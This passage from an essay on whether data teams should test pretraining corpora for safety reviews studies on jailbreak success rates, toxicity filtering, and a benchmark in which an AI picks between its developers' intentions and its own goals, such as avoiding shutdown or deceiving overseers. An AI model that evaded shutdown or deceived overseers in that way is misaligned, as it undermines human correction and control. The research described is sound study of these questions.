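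Agent tests can be even more expensive. In these tests, a model carries out a task by running commands, reading files and correcting its mistakes. Each step requires at least one call to the model, and a task can take dozens of steps. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost of running three leading models once through each of five agent benchmarks. A run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, cost between $715 and $935. The most expensive run, Claude 5 on a benchmark of software tasks that involve images, cost $2,270, and the cheapest cost $64.

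These benchmarks measure capability, but a safety test in which a model acts over many steps would be expensive for the same reason. Testing 416 models at $715 a pass would cost about $297,000, nearly 9 percent of DCLM's training bill. Shi and colleagues add that a team may repeat such tests dozens of times while developing one system.

The prices are for leading commercial models. A proxy model would cost far less per token, but it would fail almost every task, because a 400M base model can't reliably follow an instruction, let alone work through a repair. Cost is a good argument against agent tests in data ablations, but at this scale even free tests would reveal little about the corpus.

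### Repeating the training runs

The calculations so far assume that a team tests one model per corpus. Because scores vary with the random seed, the team may need several models per corpus to tell whether the corpus caused a small difference.

Statisticians have a standard formula for the number of runs. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of scores between seeds, and $d$ the smallest difference between corpora that the team wants to detect. The number of runs per corpus is then

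$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2s^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,s^2}{d^2}$$

The value 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence, so the team would wrongly report a difference 5 percent of the time when none existed. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, so the team would detect a true difference of size $d$ four times out of five. The factor of 2 accounts for uncertainty in both corpora's scores. The formula assumes that both scores vary equally between seeds, and it is slightly optimistic when $n$ is very small.

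If the standard deviation and the difference are both 2 points, the formula gives 15.7, so the team needs 16 runs per corpus. At DCLM's 1B scale, one run takes 240 H100 hours and costs about $960, so 16 runs take 3,840 hours and cost about $15,400. At the largest scale, 16 runs would take 116,800 hours, which is more than Penedo and colleagues used for all their FineWeb experiments.

The standard deviation of 2 points is the upper figure that Magnusson and colleagues found for capability tests of 1B-parameter models. If it were 1 point, four runs would be enough.

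Chang and colleagues measured the equivalent for a safety test of how often models complied with jailbreak prompts, measured as the share of answers that were not refusals. A single model's score typically differed from the average for its corpus by 3.44 points. This figure includes variation from both pretraining and post-training, so it is larger than the variation from the pretraining seed alone. The table shows how many runs each level of variation would require.

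| Difference to detect | Runs per corpus if $s$ = 2 | H100 hours at 1B | Runs per corpus if $s$ = 3.44 | H100 hours at 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 16 | 3,840 | 47 | 11,280 |
| 3.5 points | 6 | 1,440 | 16 | 3,840 |
| 5 points | 3 | 720 | 8 | 1,920 |
| 10 points | 1 | 240 | 2 | 480 |

The row for 3.5 points is probably the most relevant to refusals, because the averages of the 25 corpora had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. A team would need about 16 models per corpus to detect a difference of that size reliably. It would need only two per corpus for a difference of 10 points, so a small experiment could still catch a corpus that made models much easier to jailbreak.

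Repeating only the post-training is cheaper but would not solve the problem. Chang and colleagues estimated that the corpus accounted for 49 percent of the variation in refusal rates, the pretraining run for 32 percent and the post-training seed for 19 percent. These estimates have wide ranges, but they suggest that pretraining, the more expensive stage, causes more of the noise than post-training.

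Other studies suggest that safety scores can vary more than capability scores, although most used older kinds of model. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) used different random seeds to train classifiers that detect toxic comments. For one type of classifier, accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 across seeds, while a measure of fairness ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. That variation came from fine-tuning, but *The MultiBERTs* (2021) also found an effect of pretraining when it tested copies of the early language model BERT that had different pretraining seeds. Their average scores on a Winogender measure of gender bias had a spread of 0.11, compared with an expected 0.05 if the pretraining run made no difference.

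*Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) found that bias scores for individual professions had a correlation of only about 0.60 between pretraining runs, so a profession that looked strongly stereotyped in one model might not in another. Sometimes safety scores are not much more variable than capability scores. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement, varied only somewhat more than MMLU scores across fine-tuning seeds.

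Some of this variation may come from poor tests. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found that scores on gender-bias tests varied widely. The researchers suspect that the tests were unreliable, because they had too few questions or badly written ones, and that the models' actual bias varied less. If they are right, training more models is an expensive way to deal with the problem. A longer, better test would add very little to the computing cost, though people would have to write it.

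Teams may not hold capability tests to the standard in the formula either. Penedo and colleagues used two runs for each version of FineWeb. With two runs, a team can reliably detect a difference of about 2.8 standard deviations, so if the standard deviation is 2 points, it would miss most gaps smaller than 5.6 points. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports single runs in its main experiments "due to compute constraints".

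This often works because teams average many capability tests, so the noise in one partly cancels the noise in another. In the same study, one model trained with three seeds had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. With variation that small, a team could detect a one-point difference with about one run per corpus. With the 3.44 points of variation that Chang and colleagues measured, the team would need 186 runs. The comparison is rough, since three seeds give only a crude estimate and the models differ, but it shows why a method that works for average capability may be too noisy for a single safety score.

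A noisy result can still be useful. Chang and colleagues found that comparing one model from each of two corpora ranked the corpora in the same order as the six-model averages 76.6 percent of the time. Magnusson and colleagues obtained a similar decision accuracy for capability, about 80 percent, with 150M-parameter models, though they were using those models to predict results at a larger scale. A team that accepts a one-in-five chance of error on capability should not reject a safety test merely because it is wrong slightly more often. The team should treat small differences as unresolved and investigate large ones.

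The need for replication is therefore the most convincing part of the argument from cost. It justifies caution about ranking similar corpora by safety, especially at 7B, where each extra run takes thousands of H100 hours, but it does not justify leaving models untested once a team has trained them. Chang and colleagues could run their comparison because Magnusson and colleagues had already trained and released three models per corpus. Post-training, generation and grading took about 4,970 H200 hours, while pretraining all 75 base models again would have taken nearly 56,000.

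### Staff time and comparability

Engineering work is harder to price than computing. Someone has to choose a test, adapt its code to the models, remove questions that also appear in the training data, and check that the results make sense. Chang and colleagues, for example, converted the released models to a different software format, confirmed that the outputs matched those of the original code, and removed prompts that overlapped with their post-training data. Checks, test runs and other supporting jobs used about 950 H200 hours, or 8 percent of the project's total.

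They also had to check the judge, partly by having two researchers each label 1,200 answers by hand. The judge often mistook refusals for compliance. Its labels gave an average failure-to-refuse rate of 52.8 percent, which the team revised to 27.8 percent after an audit. An error that affects every corpus equally will not change the ranking, but a team can't know whether the error is equal until someone has read a sample of answers from models trained on different corpora. This checking can easily cost more than the judge's fees.

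Most of this labour is needed only once, however. After a team has set up and checked a test, running it on another model takes little effort, so the labour per model is small in a project with hundreds of experiments. Coding agents can probably do much of the programming now, which weakens the objection further. People still need to decide what the test should measure and check whether the judge's labels are right.

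Changing a benchmark can also make its old results harder to use. Adding another safety task to the 53 tasks in DCLM's EXTENDED average would lower a model's score from 21.5 to 21.1 if the model did no better than guessing on the new task. That drop is four times the difference in score between the two quality filters that nearly tied. Comparing old and new entries fairly would then require retesting the old models, which is possible only if their developers have kept them. mlfoundations' correction of its averages in 2025 caused a similar problem.

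This is a good reason not to keep changing the main average, but a team can report safety scores separately, as Li and colleagues did in their appendix.

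## The view that there is no agreed safety target

Even if safety tests cost nothing, a team would still have to decide which ones to run and what counts as a good result. A leaderboard ranks its entries, so it needs a score that everyone wants to move in the same direction. Capability scores meet this requirement because everyone wants a corpus that makes models better at subjects such as school science.

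Arguably, no single number measures safety. A model that refuses every request never helps a criminal, but it is useless. A model trained on little abusive text may write less abuse but also fail to recognise it, which matters to a company using it to moderate a forum. A research group that ranked corpora by one safety measure would impose its priorities on everyone who later trained on the winning corpus. It can therefore seem more responsible to leave the choice to developers, who know how people will use their products.

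### FineWeb's rules for choosing benchmarks

This argument also has a technical version. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues chose benchmarks on which scores varied little between models trained on different random samples of the same corpus, rose steadily or almost steadily during training, and were above chance for models of 1.7 billion parameters. They wanted a score from a small sample to represent the whole corpus and reliably show how that data affected the model.

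These rules could exclude many safety tests without anyone deciding that safety was unimportant. Before training, a model produces random tokens, which seldom form sentences and so are seldom abusive. As it learns from web text, it becomes able to write insults, so its toxic output can rise early in training. What happens later may depend on the corpus. A toxicity test would therefore fail the second rule even though it measures something developers care about.

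Refusal tests do not easily meet the third rule. A base model may refuse almost nothing, whichever corpus it was trained on, and a test can't rank models that all score near zero. Refusal tests also have no natural chance level, unlike a four-option exam. Post-training the models first helps, but the results may then fail the first rule. In the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues, a single model typically differed from its corpus average by about as much as the corpora differed from one another.

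The first and third rules are sensible for any test, but the second is stricter than necessary. A team needs scores that respond predictably to training, and a steadily rising toxicity rate would do that too. Requiring improvement favours tests that models pass more often simply because they have become more capable.

### Toxicity filters and their side effects

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, showed that two reasonable safety goals can conflict. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 and the Pile, a corpus that combines 22 sources such as books, code and research papers. They scored each document from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely) using Perspective API, a classifier trained on online forum comments. They then removed every document above a threshold, which they lowered in steps from 0.95 to 0.3.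 They also tried an inverse filter that removed the least toxic documents.

They measured toxic generation by giving each model the beginnings of texts, along with prompts about gender, race and religion. They sampled 25 or 50 continuations of each and used Perspective to count the toxic ones. They measured recognition by fine-tuning each model to detect hateful or offensive text and testing it on new examples. They measured general performance on more than two dozen question-answering datasets. The table gives the results for C4 as percentage changes from the unfiltered corpus.

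| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

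When the prompt was harmless, the strictest filter cut the chance of getting a toxic continuation in 25 tries from 41.8 to 19.8 percent. But models trained with that filter were the worst at recognising toxicity and answering questions, perhaps partly because it discarded 39 percent of the text. Models trained with the inverse filter recognised toxicity best on every dataset, but they also produced the most toxic output.

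A leaderboard would favour the strictest filter if it rewarded low toxic output, but would favour adding more toxic text if it rewarded the ability to recognise toxicity. Longpre and colleagues advise developers to put recognition first when they choose pretraining data, because later methods can curb toxic output. DCLM's final model later showed a similar pattern, with a low rate of toxic output but the worst score of four models on CivilComments, which tests whether a model can recognise toxic comments.

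Longpre and colleagues also tested the kind of quality filter that Google had used for its PaLM and GLaM models, which favours text resembling Wikipedia and books. At all four thresholds, the filter raised the average question-answering score by 0.7 to 2.5 percent and toxic generation by 7 to 11 percent. A team that measured only question answering would have adopted the filter without learning that it increased toxic generation.

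These results come from single training runs, and some of the changes are small enough to be noise. Longpre and colleagues list two sets of results for unfiltered C4, and the rate of toxic answers to prompts about gender, race and religion was 3.9 percent in one and 3.4 percent in the other. The comparison uses the lower figure, which makes the quality filters look worse. Measured against the other set, they raised toxic generation by only about 3 to 6 percent. The effect of the strict toxicity filters is much too large to explain this way, though it may be somewhat overstated, since Perspective was used both to select the documents to remove and to score the models' output.

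### What the filters take out

Filters intended to remove harmful text are also based on different definitions of harm. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the filtering approaches into eight types, including banned-word lists, toxicity classifiers, lists of blocked websites and brief appeals to a company's safety policy. They found that recent reports disclose less than those from a few years earlier. They found no mention of a strategy for ten of the models they list, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

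They then ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. In each sample they found about 128,000 mentions of people whose gender and origin they could look up in Wikidata, a public database. They counted how many of these mentions each filter removed.

Two teams could both say they had removed toxic text but have removed quite different text, depending on the filters they used. The three toxicity classifiers flagged 459, 2,155 and 2,649 sentences. Only 36 percent of the sentences flagged by the classifier used to clean Dolma were also flagged by the one used for the Pile. The two word lists also differed, as the most common matches for one were sexual terms, while the other mostly caught words connected with race, along with the phrase "married to".

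Stranisci and Hardmeier's main concern is that these filters make women less visible. The banned-word list used for C4 removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men. Among people from formerly colonised countries and related minorities, it removed 3.0 percent of mentions of women and 1.6 percent of mentions of men. Most of the other harm filters also removed a larger share of mentions of women, though Perspective showed hardly any difference.

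By Stranisci and Hardmeier's counts, the banned-word list would lower women's share of all mentions only slightly, from 21.5 to 21.2 percent. Some of that loss may be intended, since pornographic actor was the occupation removed most often among Western women. They trained no models, so they could not tell whether the missing mentions would change a model's behaviour. Still, the result shows that reducing harmful text and preserving the representation of women are separate goals, and that progress on one can somewhat worsen the other.

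Quality filters had much larger effects. One that favoured pages resembling OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts, removed 45 percent of all sentences but only 31 percent of those the harm filters had flagged, so the share of flagged sentences rose by about a quarter. A filter that favoured Wikipedia-like pages had a similar but smaller effect. This is one possible reason quality filtering raised toxic output in the experiments by Longpre and colleagues.

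### How many safety tests there are

A team looking for a standard test would find a very crowded field. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving safety, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 59 appeared in 2024 alone. They describe safety as a concept without a unifying definition and sort the datasets by purpose:

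| Purpose | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Several aspects of safety at once | 53 |
| Social bias | 33 |
| One specific aspect, such as flattering the user | 25 |
| Ethical, moral or social values | 23 |
| Other, such as training moderation tools | 10 |

Few of these tests suit base models. Only nine ask the model to complete a piece of text and another 24 use multiple-choice questions, while 88 use prompts written for a chat assistant. A group running data ablations therefore has far fewer ready-made tests to choose from than the full count. The completion tests also tend to be older, and Röttger and colleagues consider them a poor reflection of how people use chatbots.

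Developers have not settled on a common set of safety datasets either. The review looked at 29 leading model releases as of July 2024. Thirteen reported no safety results. The other sixteen varied widely in what they tested, and eleven of them used private data. The releases used only 14 open datasets in total, six of which appeared once. Nine popular benchmark collections used 26 safety datasets, and 17 of those appeared in only one collection.

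These figures are good evidence that there is no standard, but weaker evidence of disagreement about what safety means. A test for gender bias and a test for help with cyberattacks can both be worth running, just as a developer can want a model to be good at both mathematics and reading. Some tests are also fairly well established. Eight of the 29 releases reported TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common misconceptions, and six reported BBQ. However, a test's popularity is a poor guide to how much it adds.

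### Whether safety tests measure something separate

Some safety tests mostly measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked this by giving each of 26 chat models a single capability score and comparing it with the model's safety test results. It repeated much of the analysis with 27 base models.

They started with a table $B$ of results on 12 capability benchmarks, with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. With these weights written as $PC_1$, the score for model $i$ is

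$$\text{Capability}_i=(B\cdot PC_1)_i$$

For the chat models, the capability score captured 71 percent of the variation across all 12 benchmarks. Ren and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety test, scoring the tests so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of 100 percent means the two put the models in the same order, and −100 percent means the order is reversed. For comparison, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was 67.5 percent.

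| Test | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judges everyday moral situations correctly | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Answers correctly when the passage contains the answer | 76.8% |
| Winogender | Interprets pronouns correctly whatever the gender | 75.6% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
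| CrowS-Pairs | Does not favour stereotyped sentences | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Does not fall back on stereotypes when the passage lacks the answer | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

With only 26 models, a correlation between about −39 and 39 percent could easily arise by chance, so Discrim-Eval, CrowS-Pairs and the ambiguous half of BBQ show no clear relationship with capability. The top four tests on the list do show one. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when a developer presents a gain on a test that tracks capability as progress on safety, because a larger model would probably have scored higher anyway. TruthfulQA, the open safety test that developers reported most often, is near the top of the list, as is Winogender, which supplies two of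 the four safety-related tasks in DCLM's EXTENDED average.

This makes the problem with FineWeb's second rule more serious. Tests like the top four are likely to improve steadily during training and pass the rule, but a team may learn little from them that it hasn't already learned from MMLU. It would learn more from the sycophancy test, because more capable models tended to do worse on it, but the same pattern would make that test likely to fail the rule. The correlation with capability was almost the same for base models, at −65.6 percent.

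These correlations may not hold in data ablations, which compare models of the same size. The chat models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. Height and reading ability are strongly correlated across a whole school, because older children are taller and read better, but only weakly among children of the same age. Similarly, TruthfulQA scores could track capability closely across models of very different sizes and still differ between two equally large models trained on different corpora in a way that MMLU scores don't. Researchers could test this directly with the 1B models that Magnusson and colleagues released for 25 corpora. Ren and colleagues also used models from 2024 and earlier, and the correlations may differ for newer ones.

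### Capability has no single target either

The main reply to the argument from disagreement is that teams adopted capability benchmarks without settling what those benchmarks should measure. FineWeb's rules for benchmarks cover reliability, but not whether a benchmark reflects what people want from a language model. Penedo and colleagues used academic tests to build the corpus despite having doubts about them.

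Capability goals conflict too, but nobody concluded from this that capability was too contested to measure. To create FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had a classifier rate pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They kept pages rated at least 3 because that minimum gave the best compromise between knowledge and reasoning tests, such as MMLU, and other tests, such as HellaSwag. In the experiments by Longpre and colleagues, the lightest quality filter raised scores on academic questions by 6.4 percent and lowered scores on questions about books by 2.2 percent.

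Even if everyone wants both of those scores to go up and disagrees only about how much weight to give each, that doesn't make safety different. The same is true of toxic generation and toxicity recognition, since almost any developer would like less of the first and more of the second. Refusal rates are harder to judge because a higher rate can be good or bad. A team can instead report separately how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Most people would agree that lower is better for both. Röttger and colleagues list XSTest among the datasets that test for false refusals.

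With separate scores, developers can also make some choices without agreeing on how to weight them. Longpre and colleagues tested both C4's list of banned words and the Perspective filters. The word list reduced toxic generation by 25.6 percent, and Perspective with a threshold of 0.5 reduced it by 35 percent. Both reduced recognition by 1.8 percent. On these two measures, a developer could prefer Perspective without deciding how much recognition matters. When one corpus is better on one measure and worse on another, the developer has to weigh them, but can do so for a particular product, such as a moderation tool or a children's tutor.

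A research group doesn't stay neutral by leaving safety out of the comparison. The filter that favoured pages like OpenWebText raised women's share of mentions from 21.5 to 24.7 percent, a much bigger change than any of the harm filters made, and it increased the concentration of flagged sentences. A group that chooses such a filter for capability alone still affects both, and it doesn't know how unless it tests for them.

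The reply is therefore a good argument against reporting no safety results, but a weaker one against ranking by capability. Separate scores don't produce a single winner, and any [rule for combining them](#) would reopen the dispute about weights. Separate reporting also requires some agreement, because if each group picks its own tests, readers can't compare corpora, and a group can publish only the results that make its dataset look good. Röttger and colleagues call for shared testing protocols for this reason, though they acknowledge that open-ended behaviour is harder to test in a standard way than factual knowledge. Shared protocols would require research groups to agree on a few tests worth running on every corpus, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition of safety.

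## The view that safety belongs to later stages of training

Few people use a base model directly, and post-training largely determines how the finished model behaves. On this view, a safety test on a base model measures behaviour that users will never see. By contrast, a model acquires most of its knowledge and reasoning during pretraining, and developers can't easily add them afterwards. People who hold this view conclude that a data team should choose the corpus that gives the most capable model and leave safety to the post-training team.

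Post-training is also much easier to repeat. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used about 20,000 GPU hours for each complete training run but only 30 for the last stage of post-training. If someone discovers a new jailbreak, a developer can add examples of it and repeat that stage within a day, whereas changing the corpus means repeating the whole training run. Companies also want different limits for different products, which they can set by post-training one base model in several ways.

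*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states the main premise, that "fewer base models are used straight out of the box each day". It argues that developers should treat pretraining and post-training as one system and judge it by the final result. Longpre and colleagues similarly advised developers to worry less about toxic output at the pretraining stage, because later methods can curb it. Neither group says that capability scores are enough, but researchers who stop a data ablation at the base model treat them as enough in practice. Penedo and colleagues, who tested FineWeb this way, conceded that their evaluation was "by necessity limited" and did not claim that this was harmless.

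The argument depends on whether post-training erases the differences in safety between corpora, which is disputed. If it does, testing for them in a data ablation is wasted effort. Even if the differences survive, leaving out safety does harm only when the most capable corpus is not also the safest.

The jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues compared models pretrained on ordinary corpora. After identical post-training, the choice of corpus still accounted for about half of the variation in refusal rates, though the differences between corpora were modest. Other researchers have changed the corpus more deliberately and found larger effects.

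### Harmful requests and later fine-tuning

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues measured how models responded to harmful requests after pretraining, after post-training, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic text, and used classifiers to rate web text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5.

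They built their safety corpus in steps, first keeping only text rated 0. They then added text rated 1 to 3, rewritten to explain why the content was sensitive. They turned text rated 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and later turned those dialogues into educational articles about the ethics involved. All the models then received nearly identical post-training, which included examples of refusals. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that worked.

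| Stage | Standard corpus | Safety corpus | Safety corpus with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After post-training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The researchers inserted a warning tag into harmful passages during pretraining, so the model learned to predict the tag near such material. SafeBeam, a method of generating text, looks one token ahead and discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag. The paper's headline reduction, from 38.8 to about 8 percent, therefore depends on this generation method as well as on the pretraining data.

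After post-training, almost no attacks succeeded on models from either corpus, but one round of training on harmless mathematics data brought back most of the vulnerability, along with a gap of nearly 16 points between the two corpora. A team that tested only the post-trained models, shown in the middle row, would have found almost no difference between the corpora and could have concluded that safety can be left to post-training. The safety corpus reduced the damage from the mathematics training but did not prevent it. Maini and colleagues describe the increase for their own models as marginal, which is hard to reconcile with a rise from 0.7 to 23.0 percent.

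A developer could respond by repeating the safety training after every round of fine-tuning. That may work for a company that controls its model, but not for a developer who publishes a model's parameters, because anyone can then fine-tune the model without repeating the safety training.

Comparing the versions of the corpus from each step of its construction also shows whether a team choosing by capability score would have picked the safest one. The attack rates below are from the final stage, after fine-tuning on mathematics, and the capability score is the average over nine benchmarks.

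| Corpus | Attack success | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| With rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| With refusal dialogues | 25.1% | Not reported |
| With refusal dialogues and ethics articles | 23.0% | 42.9% |

A team looking only at capability would have stopped at the rewritten text, but by giving up 0.6 points of average capability it could have cut the attack rate by a further 10.6 points. The capability differences are so small that they could easily be seed variance, so the team might have given up nothing. Removing all the text rated above 0, the simplest intervention, raised the attack rate by 5 points. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn how to respond to harmful material it has never seen.

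In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), a group that includes several of the same researchers, trained models on safe text alone for the first 0, 20, 60 or 100 percent of pretraining, then introduced the rewritten text and refusals. The model that saw only safe text throughout was the least safe base model, which again counts against simple filtering. With ordinary text generation, introducing the other data at 20 or 60 percent gave the safest models before and after post-training, but after fine-tuning on mathematics, 0 and 20 percent were the better starting points.

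In this case, choosing a model by its capability score would have done little harm. The model trained on safety data from the start had the highest average capability score, 37.2 percent, against 35.6 to 36.7 percent for the others, and it was also among the safest after fine-tuning. Sam and colleagues used the earlier study's datasets and model size, so their results extend its findings without independently replicating them.

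*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) supports the claim that what models learn in pretraining lasts longer. It compares models that learned to write short reflections on safety only during post-training with models that learned to do so in both stages. Further fine-tuning quickly erased the habit in models that had learned it only in post-training. When asked to classify responses as safe or unsafe, these models caught 80.4 percent of the unsafe ones. Models that had learned the habit in both stages caught 91.2 percent, though a slightly larger share of their warnings were false. The classification scores are only indirect evidence about behaviour, because recognising an unsafe response is a different skill from avoiding one.

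### How models say an AI system should act

Tice and colleagues studied a different outcome, which they call misalignment. They wrote 4,174 questions that each describe an AI system in a high-stakes situation and offer two actions. The first respects its developers' intentions. The second serves the AI system's own goals, for instance by avoiding shutdown or deceiving its overseers. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which a model picks the second action.

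The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of DCLM's corpus and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, varying only the text about AI. For the filtered corpus, they removed documents that mentioned AI systems, about 9 percent of the total, and replaced them with repeats of other documents. For other versions, they added synthetic articles, papers and stories in which AI systems behaved well or badly. When they did this throughout training, the synthetic documents made up about 1 percent of the tokens. Some versions included them only in a final stage of a billion tokens, half of which were synthetic.

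Every model then received the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows misalignment rates on the questions for which the team had written matching documents. The capability score is the average of seven benchmarks after post-training.

| Text about AI in the corpus | Base model | After post-training | Capability |
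|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 49% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 48% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 46% |
| Bad behaviour added at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 49% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 45% |
| Good behaviour added at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% | 47% |
| Filtered, good behaviour added throughout | 4.2% | 15.6% | 47% |
| Filtered, good behaviour added at the end | 2.8% | 11.9% | 48% |

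Post-training removed only about two-fifths of the gap between the unfiltered corpus and the one with good examples throughout, reducing it from 35.5 points to 21.7. On questions without matching documents, the finished models still scored 29.2 and 9.6 percent, so they had not simply memorised answers.

Filtering added little once the corpus contained good examples. When those examples appeared throughout training, the finished model did slightly worse with filtered text than with unfiltered text, with a rate of 15.6 percent against 13.2. When the examples came at the end, filtering helped by about 3 points. Filtering alone lowered the rate after post-training from 34.9 to 30.8 percent, about the difference one might see between two ordinary corpora.

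There are several reasons for caution. The unfiltered base model's 45 percent may show that it hardly understood the questions, not that it preferred to deceive people, since a model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time. The team trained only one model per corpus because of the cost, and its error margins cover only differences in question wording. The safety examples in post-training also dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than deception or avoiding shutdown. Post-training aimed at those problems might have removed more of the difference.

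Results from other developers' models make that last possibility more plausible. OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, two finished models of similar size, had misalignment rates of 17.3 and 15.2 percent on the same questions. These rates were close to the best in the table, although the models' developers had not used the synthetic documents. A low rate is therefore possible without them, but the comparison can't show whether pretraining or post-training was responsible, because both differed from those in the experiment. Post-training also removed most of the differences the team had found in personality tests for traits such as narcissism and psychopathy.

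The success of examples added at the end also suggests a compromise in which a data team could choose its main corpus by capability and leave safety to the last stage of pretraining, instead of waiting for post-training. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested that timing with models of 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. They inserted first-person comments averaging 53 tokens into about 10 percent of the documents, which added only about 0.55 percent to the training text. Each comment applied a constitution, a written statement of the values the model should follow, to the text before it.

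Some models were trained with the comments throughout pretraining, and others only during midtraining. Two further models had no comments, and one of these also learned nothing from documents rated harmful. All the models then received the same post-training. Adding comments, even only during midtraining, made the finished models harder to jailbreak than the two without them. But only the models with comments from the beginning chose safer actions in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Their advantage over the midtraining-only version grew from about 4 points for a 1.7B model trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 points for the 3B model.

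Both studies found that late pretraining can protect against some failures, but their results differ on whether it can change a model's choices in dilemmas. One used documents about AI and the other used comments in an assistant's voice, and nobody yet knows whether that explains the difference. Minder and colleagues also found that the benefits shrank when the post-training examples did not match the character established in the comments. Post-training can therefore determine how much of the corpus's effect users see, even when it doesn't erase that effect.

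### Toxic text that makes detoxification easier

Li, Chen and colleagues found a case in which choosing a corpus by the base model's safety score would have led to the wrong choice. They trained 1B models on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up as much as 25 percent of the total. Each mixture was used to train two models with different seeds. They measured toxicity by prompting the models with ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, and scoring the output from 0 to 100 with the Perspective classifier.

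| Treatment | Clean corpus | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The 4chan model started out more toxic than the comparison model but was less toxic after every treatment. The difference was small after fine-tuning on example answers, but grew to more than 11 points once the models had also learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Steering, which pushes the activity of certain components away from a direction associated with toxicity while the model writes, worked best.

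Li, Chen and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model has more concepts than internal dimensions, so it must represent some of them along overlapping directions. For concept $i$, they define the overlap, or entanglement, as

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is the direction, of length 1, that represents the concept. A value near 1 means that some other concept shares almost the same direction, so changing one also changes the other. A value near 0 means that developers can adjust the concept with few side effects. In a tiny artificial model, entanglement fell for patterns that had been rare in the training data as the researchers added more examples of them. In the 1B models, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity identified toxic text about 1 percentage point more accurately, on average, when the corpus included 4chan. This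 fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

The 4chan mixtures also contained more text in total than the clean corpus, and both were tiny by current standards. Without steering, the toxic data did not make the model more resistant to an automated jailbreak, which succeeded on 80 percent of prompts for the clean model and 82 percent for the 4chan model. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46 and 38.5 percent, but it also made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

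Tice and colleagues found a similar reversal. Adding examples of badly behaved AI systems throughout pretraining made the base model worse than the unfiltered one (50.8 percent against 44.7), but better after post-training (26.9 percent against 34.9). Adding the same kind of text only at the end left the finished model worse, at 45.7 percent. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the safer base model remained safer after post-training and after fine-tuning on mathematics.

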